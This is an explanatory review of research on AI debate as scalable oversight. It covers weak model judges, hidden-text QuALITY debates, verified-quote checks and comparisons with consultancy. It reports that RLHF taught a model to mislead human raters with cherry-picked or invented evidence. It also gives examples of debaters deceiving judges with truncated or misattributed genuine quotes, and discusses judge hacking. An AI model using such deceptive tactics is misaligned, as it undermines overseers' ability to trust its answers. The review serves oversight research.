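# Weak language-model judges and verified evidence in debates between stronger models

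## Why weaker judges are given debates and checkable quotes

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge, a person or another model, usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Researchers want to find out whether such a judge can still supervise language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on questions it could not answer alone. In many of the experiments, called hidden-text debates, the debaters can read a long text and the judge cannot. The judge can trust only a few short quotations that a program has matched to the text.

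Judges need this kind of help because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The raters are the only check on whether an answer is correct, so if they cannot tell a right answer from a well-defended wrong one, training rewards both equally.

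In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to answer questions about stories and argue for its answers. The people judging whether the model was right could consult the story but had only three minutes. RLHF raised the share of answers they approved by 6 to 9 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. Among wrong answers, the share that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one training reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. The model had learned to defend its errors with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

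*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to help the judge by having a second system argue against the first. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent that plays to win should do best by telling the truth, because its opponent will expose any lie.

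"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali looks better until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of the passport problem alone, and had to follow only one of the many lines of argument that bear on the choice.

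Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, makes the case for debate more precise. Here the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent can give H a piece of evidence x, the answer is yes when H(q, x) accepts for some x, and H can then settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent can reply with y, the answer is yes when there is some x for which H(q, x, y) accepts for every y. Each further round adds another "some" or "every". With polynomially many rounds, the game reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

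Counting primes shows how a debate can let a weak judge settle a question it could not answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and Bob points again. For a range of 2^n numbers, about n rounds reduce the dispute to whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

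The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge never gets the last step wrong. Human judges make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues listed belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, among the reasons debate might fail.

In the original debate game, both agents choose their own answers and may agree. Most later experiments assign the answers so that exactly one debater is right and the experimenter can score the judge's verdict. They also need a baseline with only one debater, to test whether the second one helps. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) supplied a baseline called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, and the judge can question the expert. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, where a single model defends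 its answer unopposed. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant must defend a false answer half the time, whereas a model trained with RLHF may be right much more often.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

A judge can be weaker than the debaters because it has read less (an information gap) or because it can do less with the same material (a capability gap). The long-term worry is mostly about capability. But in 2018, AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so it was difficult to create a capability gap with a human judge. Irving and colleagues created an information gap instead.

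"AI safety via debate" reports one formal experiment, which used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two programs, the debaters, saw a digit that a third program, the judge, could not see. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in all. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images, where winning meant beating all nine possible lies. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% for random pixels and 85.2% for debate.

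A debater could choose which pixel to show but could not fake it, and Irving and colleagues thought debate would be hopeless without a guarantee of this kind. However, debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not disprove a claim that the digit was an 8 by showing blank pixels where an 8 would have ink. The successful lies clustered on 8s and 9s, probably for this reason. Similarly, a debater cannot use a quote to show that a sentence is missing from a story.

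Most debate experiments that hide the text from the judge use QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories of several thousand words. Readers with no time limit have already established the correct answers, so experimenters can check every verdict. Because the stories are fiction, someone who hasn't read them can rarely guess the answers from general knowledge.

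A judge that does well when the story is hidden from it may not be able to supervise a more capable system. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call the judge's handicap artificial, and expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning as well as in knowledge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), who also hid the text in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, acknowledge that access to information is only one way in which a model may be stronger than its supervisor. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from fetching evidence and not from better checking. That seems right. A judge that does well in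 a hidden-text debate can probably tell fair quotation from selective quotation, which is useful, but this is a different skill from following an argument beyond its own ability.

### The first experiments with human judges

In the first tests on QuALITY, debate did not help human judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three snippets of the text. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The 194 judges, crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds with the full story. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with snippets,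 and the story with snippets and arguments.

Snippets improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not. On the largest group of questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other two groups. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the respondents said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them, which was reasonable because one of the two arguments was always for a wrong answer. The amount of evidence still influenced the judges when they had arguments to read, with each additional snippet raising an answer's share of the votes by 4.2 percentage points.

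The writers of those arguments each made a case without seeing the other's. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also raised the time limit to five minutes, kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and let judges abstain. Under a mild incentive to abstain, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. Wrong answers rose from about 17% to about 20%, though the differences were not statistically significant, and a stronger incentive to abstain removed that rise. The researchers graded a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and both sides averaged above seven out of ten, so poor writing does not explain the result.

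Both studies let the judge see the story briefly. Michael and colleagues suspected that a judge who can skim the source learns more from it than from the debaters, and so largely ignores them, so they withheld the story from their judges. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates from the New York University debate team, served as debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of certified quotation. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1, one who was certain of the right answer scored close to 0, and one who was confident in the wrong answer scored well below −1.

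They ran the procedure with people arguing and again with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model of 2023. Every judge was human.

| Who argued | Procedure | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

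Genuine quotations are not enough by themselves, because a dishonest consultant can choose which ones the judge sees. Human consultants quoted more of the story than anyone else, yet their judges did worst. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to draw the key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Judges of human debates saw an average of 3.5% of the story and came within about nine points of the estimated ceiling of 92.5%.

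GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted little, over a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition, and judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Its weak deception, as well as its weak debating, therefore helps explain why debate and consultancy tied. Michael and colleagues concluded that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less so. This is plausible, but it rests on two levels of skill and on a difference between human debate and human consultancy that only just reaches significance (p = 0.04). The comparison was also imperfect because the researchers added consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters partway through, while the set of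 participants was changing.

### Models in place of human judges

That study took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results and produced 413 sessions. Training a model takes far more verdicts than that. Irving and colleagues had foreseen this problem and suggested training a model to predict the human verdict. They reasoned that the predictor could be less capable than the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

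Experimenters have since replaced human judges with models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did so to cut costs and test variations faster, and their study made about five million model calls. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of judge and analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

A model judge can also supply the training reward automatically. Human labels are expensive and usually collected separately, as Elasky and colleagues point out, so they delay training and may describe answers that the model no longer gives. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a smaller Gemini model to judge a stronger one throughout training, and they consider it natural for developers to let each generation of models judge the next. The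 danger is that a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's errors, as Wen and colleagues found with human judges. Researchers call this judge hacking, and with an automatic judge the model can make as many attempts at it as training allows.

The early experiments could not settle whether a model is a fair substitute for a human judge. Michael and colleagues warned that a model might have seen the QuALITY stories in its training data and answer from memory instead of using the debate. Khan and colleagues soon reported that model judges do gain from hidden-text debates. But in the October 2026 experiments of Carro and colleagues, which had a capability gap and no hidden text, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the model judges showed no comparable gain and some got worse. Human accuracy started below 50% because the design gave about half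 the judges a false belief, and it did not end far above 50%. Still, the same kind of debate affected people and most models differently, which leaves open whether a weaker model can do the judging and whether it uses a genuine quotation from a debater as a person does.

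## Setting up a debate over a text the judge cannot see

Khan and colleagues published their procedure for hidden-text debates in enough detail for others to copy, and Kenton and colleagues adopted most of it later in 2024. The debaters argue for three rounds, and the judge picks an answer after reading at most 900 words of argument. The judge can be as capable as the debaters. Khan and colleagues often used GPT-4-Turbo, the most capable model they had, as both judge and debater, so that the two differed only in what they had read.

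### Choosing the questions and answers

The questions come from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of questions meant to be answerable by reading the whole text but not by searching it. The team hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read each text and write ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Two groups of readers then tried the questions. One group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer, while the other had no time limit. Writers earned a bonus when most of the hurried readers got a question wrong and the unhurried readers got it right. The hard subset consists of the questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong, about half of the 6,737 in the final set.

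The unhurried readers also said whether each question had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader needed to answer it, and which wrong answer was the best "distractor", meaning the most tempting.

Khan and colleagues used these ratings to filter the questions. They took only questions about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, and kept a question if it met all of these conditions:

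- Every unhurried reader chose the right answer and found the question answerable and unambiguous.
- Fewer than half of the hurried readers chose the right answer.
- The writer's own answer matched the one that most readers chose.
- Readers' average rating for how much text they needed was at least 1.5, where 1 means a sentence or two and 2 means at least a long paragraph or two.

The first condition matters most for scoring, because if careful readers disagreed about the answer, the experimenters could not tell a judge's mistake from a reasonable difference of opinion. The last condition removes many questions that a debater could settle with a single quote. The filters left sets of 400 and 291 questions for model judges. There were only 200 for human judges, because a person who has judged one question about a story already knows too much to judge another.

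Khan and colleagues kept the right answer and the best distractor from the four options. The wrong answer has to be tempting because models trained with RLHF tend to give up when they have to defend something indefensible. If a debater concedes whenever it is wrong, the judge gets a perfect score and the experiment doesn't test its judgment. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the researchers found that debaters often conceded or admitted the errors in their own arguments. A long story, by contrast, usually contains something that a debater can quote in favour of either answer.

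However, the choice of distractor is less reliable than the choice of right answer. Pang and colleagues measured agreement between readers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The median was 0.71 for the right answer, but only 0.21 for the best distractor and 0.12 for the amount of text needed to answer. So some debates probably pair the right answer with a wrong one that is easy to beat. For the human experiments, Khan and colleagues checked every question and answer pair and removed those that made no sense with only two options, such as those with the answer "all of the above".

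### Running the three rounds

Each debater receives the full story, the question and both answers, and is told which answer to defend. The judge receives only the question and the answers. The median story is about 7,000 tokens (the pieces into which a language model divides text), or roughly 5,000 English words.

The two debaters get the same instructions apart from the answer they must defend, and nobody tells them which answer is right. Khan and colleagues tried giving the wrong side its own advice on how to deceive, but it often admitted to defending the wrong answer. Separate instructions could also change a debater's style in ways that reveal which side it is on. And outside an experiment, no one would know which debater should get which instructions. To reduce concessions, the researchers inserted a message before the debate, written in the debater's name, confirming which answer it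 would defend. Small changes in wording could still bring concessions back. Rewriting a small part of the consultant's instructions produced concessions on an extra 3% of the questions.

In each round, the debaters write at the same time, so each sees only the opponent's arguments from earlier rounds. In the first round, they are told to explain the background to someone who has not read the story and to make their case. In the second they attack the opponent's argument, and in the third they answer the opponent's attack. Before each argument, the debater writes a plan and a list of quotes it might use, which neither the judge nor the opponent sees. In the main experiments, each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument, and a second model without access to the story kept the one it found most persuasive.

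Khan and colleagues settled on three rounds because that was the fewest that allowed a criticism and a reply. But their model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got much worse after the second. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. They suggest that judges may be able to answer QuALITY questions from the opening arguments alone, in which case these debates barely test rebuttal. That would be a serious gap, since the argument for debate depends on one debater exposing the other's lies.

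Arguments are limited in length because model judges tend to favour longer ones, so a debater could otherwise win by writing more. The limits also give the judge similar amounts to read in debate and in consultancy. Each debater may write 150 words per turn and a consultant 300, which allows 900 words of argument over three rounds in either format. The instructions ask debaters for about 100 words, and a program rejects any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. If too few versions pass, the program shortens an overlong one to fit the limit.

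Kenton and colleagues gave debaters and consultants the same limit of 150 words, so a judge could read twice as much argument in a debate as in a consultancy. This may account for part of debate's lead in their results. In both studies, the consultants' instructions also include a line that the instructions for an ordinary debate lack: "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". This could make consultants more willing to mislead, though the difference may not matter much, because debaters are also told that their goal is to persuade the judge.

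A debate also needs some limit on quotation, because a debater who could quote the whole story would remove the information gap. Michael and colleagues' limit let the two debaters together reveal up to 1.8% of an average story per round. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, set no limit but monitored the amount of quotation while training debaters. It stayed roughly constant, but Radhakrishnan would have added a penalty or a stricter rule if it had risen sharply. Khan and colleagues relied on the overall word limit, under which the judge would see at most about a sixth of a typical story even if both debaters only quoted.

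### Checking the quotes

Khan and colleagues based their quote check on Radhakrishnan's. It works in four steps:

1. The debater copies a passage from the story into its argument and puts a tag at each end to mark it as a quote.
2. A program converts the passage and the story to lower case, strips the punctuation from both, and searches the story for the passage.
3. If the program finds the same words in the same order, it replaces the tags with new ones that mark the quote as verified. If it does not, it marks the quote as unverified. It ignores any text that the debater puts in ordinary quotation marks without tags.
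4. The argument, with its labels, joins the transcript that the judge and both debaters read.

Khan and colleagues told the judge that verified quotes match the story exactly, and that it should not trust unverified quotes or anything in ordinary quotation marks. They also told it to consider the strengths and weaknesses of each side's arguments, decide how far the verified quotes make them trustworthy, and then choose an answer. They had to make these instructions strict because, with earlier versions, the judge believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. Human judges saw verified quotes highlighted in green and unverified ones in yellow.

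Kenton and colleagues write that debaters and judges both have access to the checking tool. In practice, the program runs on the debaters' arguments and the judge only reads the labels. The judge cannot search the story or submit a sentence for checking, unlike judges in some other experiments, which have tools to check claims themselves. To find out whether a debater has cut a quote short, the judge can only ask, and only in versions of the procedure that allow questions.

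The labels also affect the debaters, who are told that unverified quotes will count against them and are encouraged to point out when an opponent offers no quotes or misleading ones. The program also labels each of the 16 versions of an argument before the second model chooses between them. That model has the same instructions as the judge about trusting quotes, so it should tend to discard versions with unverified quotes before the judge sees them.

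Kenton and colleagues made one change to the tags, replacing "quote" with "passage", and kept the program's task the same. When they asked models for quotes, the models often looked for dialogue and overlooked narration that would have supported their case better. The problem was worse with texts that had no characters, such as the Wikipedia articles in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The models often extracted nothing from these texts.

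An invented example shows how the check works. Suppose the question is why Captain Dorsey turns her ship around. The right answer is that the pumps failed, and the wrong one is that the crew forced her to. The story contains these lines:

*The pumps failed at noon, and Dorsey turned the ship for home. "They threatened to mutiny if I turned back," she told the doctor that night. "I turned back anyway."*

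The debater with the right answer tags the first passage in the table below, and the debater with the wrong answer tags the other two.

| Tagged passage | Label | Comparison with the story |
|---|---|---|
| "The pumps failed at noon, and Dorsey turned the ship for home" | Verified | Same words, same meaning |
| "They threatened to mutiny unless I turned back" | Unverified | "Unless" has replaced "if" |
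| "They threatened to mutiny" | Verified | Same words, but the crew wanted to keep going |

The altered quote and the shortened one support the same false claim. The program catches the first because one word is different, but it passes the second because every word is genuine. The opponent can correct the shortened quote by giving the whole sentence. In a consultancy, nobody would give the rest unless the judge thought to ask how the sentence ended.

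### What a verified quote proves

A verified label means that the story contains the quoted words in that order. A quote can start and stop anywhere, so a debater can leave out a "not" or an "if" that changes the meaning. Because the program ignores punctuation, a debater could also turn a character's question into a statement and still pass. The program that trims arguments to the word limit can also cut a quote short, in which case it closes the tag at the cut and submits the remaining words for checking.

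The label also does not show who is speaking. In one of Khan and colleagues' debates, the question was what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, two aliens on Earth explain their work to each other: Paul is looking for meat, and the narrator is scouting for places to bring thrill-seeking tourists. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's lines and attributed them to Paul. The other debater objected but kept repeating Paul's own lines, which do not name him either. It could have quoted the next sentence, in which Paul frowns and complains that the tourist business might spoil good meat. The human judge noticed that no verified quote identified the speaker, but still leaned towards the wrong answer, with 55% confidence, partly because the narrator's lines were highlighted as a quote, which showed only that they were in the story.

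In another debate, a debater did correct a quote that the other side had used out of context. The wrong answer was that a boy called Eddie teaches his friend Teena about isotopes on a hike, and its defender quoted Eddie's explanations at length. The opponent replied that the lesson took place at dinner after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope was. The human judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence. The debaters' quotes were all compatible, and the judge needed the argument to see how they fitted together.

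A judge also cannot tell from verified quotes what a debater has left out. One consultant had to argue that a man called Haron Gorka was unknown in a town because he used a false name. It quoted the post office worker and the police, who had never heard of him. It left out a line about travelling for centuries and visiting "every habitable star system", which points to the right answer, that he was a visitor from space. The judge asked sensible questions, got more quotes from puzzled townspeople, and leaned towards the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that human judges had failed to draw out the key evidence in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong.

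A true claim may also have no quote to support it. One consultant correctly argued that the authorities in a story did not use brain implants to prevent crime. The model questioning it asked twice for evidence about implants, but the consultant could only reply that the story never mentioned them. The human judge accepted this because there was plenty of evidence for the other methods. Khan and colleagues found that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong.

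An unverified label is ambiguous too, because the judge sees the same label on an honest slip as on an invented quote. In a debate that Kenton and colleagues reprint, a debater quoted an article on the bile duct and used an ellipsis to skip some text. The quote failed verification because the words on either side of the ellipsis are not adjacent in the article. To estimate how many quotes were invented, Khan and colleagues counted only those longer than seven words that shared no sequence of words with the story. By this measure, which the judges did not have, GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotes than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

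### Whether such a check could exist elsewhere

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without the quote check, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a false version of the story to support it. The opponent could object, but the judge could not test either account. The researchers expect useful forms of debate to depend on some equivalent of the check, such as quotations from trusted sources or data from experiments. They also note that a stronger model may know things it cannot easily cite.

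Kenton and colleagues doubt that such a tool is realistic when people oversee far more capable systems, and suspect that the quotes help QuALITY judges more than the arguments do. Their doubt is reasonable for open questions in science or policy. The check works on QuALITY because the story is the final authority on what happened in it, so neither side can dispute a sentence quoted from it. A scientific paper can be wrong, and quoting it exactly does not correct the error. The objection is weaker for questions about what a document contains, such as a contract or a computer system's log, because a program can detect an altered quotation however capable the debaters are. A stronger model may still be better at choosing genuine sentences that mislead, and the judge then depends on an equally strong opponent to supply the missing context. QuALITY tests only a small part of this range of questions.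 Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, agreed in a forum comment that it is a narrow domain and that debate needs results from others.

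## Measuring whether debate helps the judge

If a judge picks the right answer in 76% of debates, how much the debates helped depends on how often it would have been right without them and how often it would have been right if it could read the story. Khan and colleagues measured both, and also ran consultancies for comparison.

### The baselines

The no-text baseline is the judge's accuracy when it sees only the question and the two answers. Guessing gives 50%, so a much higher score would mean that the judge could rule out the wrong answer by common sense or had seen the story in training. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48%, so it was probably guessing rather than answering from memory.

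The full-text baseline is the judge model's accuracy when it reads the whole story without a debate. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5%. This is a sensible ceiling for a hidden-text debate because the remaining mistakes come from how the judge reads rather than from missing text.

Consultancy needs more care, because the result depends on how often the consultant is right. A judge that believed every consultant would score 100% if all of them had the right answer and 0% if none did. Khan and colleagues therefore ran each consultancy twice, once for each answer, and averaged the two accuracies. If the judge believes a share *r* of the consultants with right answers and a share *w* of those with wrong ones, the average is:

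accuracy = ½ + ½(*r* − *w*)

So the judge's score depends only on the difference between *r* and *w*, and a judge that believes every consultant gets 50%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 54% in consultancy, which means it believed consultants only about 8 percentage points more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

### How much of the gap debate closes

Performance gap recovered puts these figures on one scale. It is the share of the distance between the no-text and full-text baselines that a procedure covers:

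performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the procedure − no-text accuracy) ÷ (full-text accuracy − no-text accuracy)

For GPT-4-Turbo, the distance is 92.5 − 48 = 44.5 points. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 27.6 points to 75.6%, which covers 62% of the distance. Consultancy raised accuracy by 6 points, or 13% of the distance.

| What the GPT-4-Turbo judge had | Accuracy | Performance gap recovered |
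|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 0% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 13% |
| Debate | 75.6% | 62% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 100% |

Khan and colleagues compared model judges with human ones on only 47 questions, so a single question could move the accuracy by two points. They repeated the model comparison on 400 questions and report that debate recovered 60% of the gap. Debate also beat consultancy with each of the other model judges they tried.

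The size of debate's lead over consultancy depends partly on the procedure. When Khan and colleagues ran both for up to six rounds, accuracy rose over the rounds in consultancy but not in debate. Repeated questioning may have made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. Debate's lead would therefore be smaller at six rounds than at three. Letting a model judge question the debaters didn't improve accuracy either, and it lowered accuracy on the larger question set.

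The measure also becomes unreliable when the two baselines are close together. Suppose a judge scores 85% without an article and 90% with it. A procedure that raises its score to 87% recovers 40% of the gap, and one more correct answer per hundred questions would raise that to 60%. BoolQ has this problem because models can often answer its questions correctly without the article. QuALITY suits the measure much better because accuracy without the text was close to chance.

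### Quotes without arguments

A debate gives the judge both quotations and arguments about them, and the 62% doesn't show which of the two helped the judge. To find out, Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in three versions. The models could only quote the story in the first, could only argue without quotes in the second, and could do both as usual in the third. GPT-4-Turbo played every part.

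The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotes. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered its accuracy, because free argument helped the wrong side more than the right one. Accuracy was lower still with arguments alone, since a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Khan and colleagues still used both quotes and arguments in their main experiments because they considered the mixture more natural to read and closer to how people use language models.

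Parrish and colleagues' human judges had shown a similar pattern two years earlier. The result fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the arguments are supposed to expose the lie. On QuALITY, most of the benefit seems to come from having two models search the story for evidence on opposite sides and a program verify that the evidence is genuine.

In a quotes-only debate, the two sides still compete, because each chooses what to show and can answer a misleading quote with a better one. But arguments can still help, because some quotes make sense only with an explanation, as in the debate about Eddie's isotope lesson. The test also used only one model on one kind of question. Quotes alone would probably do worse on a question that needs several steps of reasoning from the text.

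### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

If developers train debaters on a judge's verdicts, the debaters will get better at winning, whichever answer they defend. This is only desirable if better debaters also lead the judge to the right answer more often. Khan and colleagues tested this by comparing debaters of different skill, without training any models.

They measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often it won the judge's vote. This needs no answer key, because the experimenter only has to count votes. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers, and the researchers averaged the results. They then turned the win rates into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

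expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Equal ratings give a predicted win rate of 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. The researchers chose the ratings that best reproduced the win rates they observed, with the basic version of Claude 2.1 fixed at zero. GPT-4-Turbo, with the usual choice from 16 versions of each argument, had a rating of 141 across the model judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo, with the same choice from 16 versions, had a rating of −60. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of debates between them.

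The tournament had 20 debaters, built from four language models. Some wrote more versions of each argument than others, and some revised their arguments after criticism from another model. Khan and colleagues gave each debater an overall rating, plus separate ratings for arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a different set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

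With consultants, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. This is partly arithmetic. A consultant that always wins also wins with every wrong answer, which leaves the judge at 50% accuracy. If consultants win 80% of the time on average, the judge's accuracy cannot exceed 70%, because even a judge that sided with every consultant arguing for the right answer would have to side with 60% of those arguing for a wrong one. Debate has no such limit, because each win for one debater is a loss for the other.

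Arithmetic is only part of the explanation. Khan and colleagues found that selecting the most persuasive arguments helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. They suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers, so they have more room to improve at defending wrong ones. A consultancy has no opponent to rebut these more persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

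On QuALITY, the quote check partly explains why a more persuasive debater would also be more truthful. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotes. A debater could therefore win more votes by quoting the story accurately, which also helps the judge when the debater is right. Where no program can check the evidence, a debater may find other ways to win, so there is less reason to expect persuasiveness and accuracy to rise together.

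The link was also weaker when a model other than the judge chose between the versions of each argument. All of these debaters had been trained with RLHF, which tends to make models honest, so Khan and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for a model inclined to deceive.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found the same relation with a different family of models, Qwen 2.5. They used hidden-text debates on QuALITY to rate sets of instructions for debaters, and the instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions. The correlation was 0.892, but it comes from the smallest model and ten questions. The researchers also included instructions they had deliberately kept bad, such as telling the debater to be incoherent. A bad debater loses votes and also informs the judge poorly, so these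 instructions probably made the correlation stronger than it would be among competent debaters.

### Other hidden texts

Khan and colleagues tuned their procedure on a single dataset, QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues ran hidden-text debates on 128 questions from each of three datasets: QuALITY, BoolQ and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPQA includes an expert's explanation of each right answer, which Kenton and colleagues gave to the debaters as the source text and hid from the judge. The debater with the wrong answer therefore had to find support in a text written to explain the right one.

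Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and four models served as judges. Across the three datasets, every judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. All but the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better with debate than with no text. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it read the source. Even a weak judge should therefore read the whole text if it can, and debate is worth considering only when the text is too long or the judge can't have access to it.

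On the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate still beat consultancy but gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues also repeated the persuasiveness test, with five debaters who each made only an opening argument. All five were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. In the hidden-text tasks, more persuasive debaters again led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found, and higher-rated debaters gained only slightly more from having the right answer. Choosing the best of four arguments made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive without making the judge noticeably more accurate. Researchers use such selection as a stand-in for training because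 it takes less compute, so this result suggests that some of the persuasiveness a debater gains in training could be of no use to the judge.

### Letting the model choose its side

Debate's lead over consultancy is less impressive than it looks, because few people would have doubted that debate could beat such an easy baseline. As Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, the result shows only that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear a single side that is wrong half the time.

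A harder test for debate is to compare it with "double consultancy", in which the judge sees two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and neither side replies to the other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this was the strongest baseline in earlier work that trained models to debate. The first round of Khan and colleagues' debates is almost the same as a double consultancy. Later rounds did not make the judges more accurate, so most of debate's lead on QuALITY probably comes from judges hearing both sides.

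Another way is to let the consultant choose its answer. Roger's 2024 essay *Open consultancy* proposed this and argued that it can work even with a model that may be scheming, as long as developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues tested a version without the training. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for its own answer to each question and kept only the consultancies in which it had defended that answer. For open debate, they used the existing debates and marked the debater whose answer matched the model's own as the protagonist.

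With access to the source text, the model chose the right answer 88% of the time. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. So the objection is correct about accuracy, because adding an opponent makes the judge less accurate when the consultant is usually right and can choose which answer to argue for.

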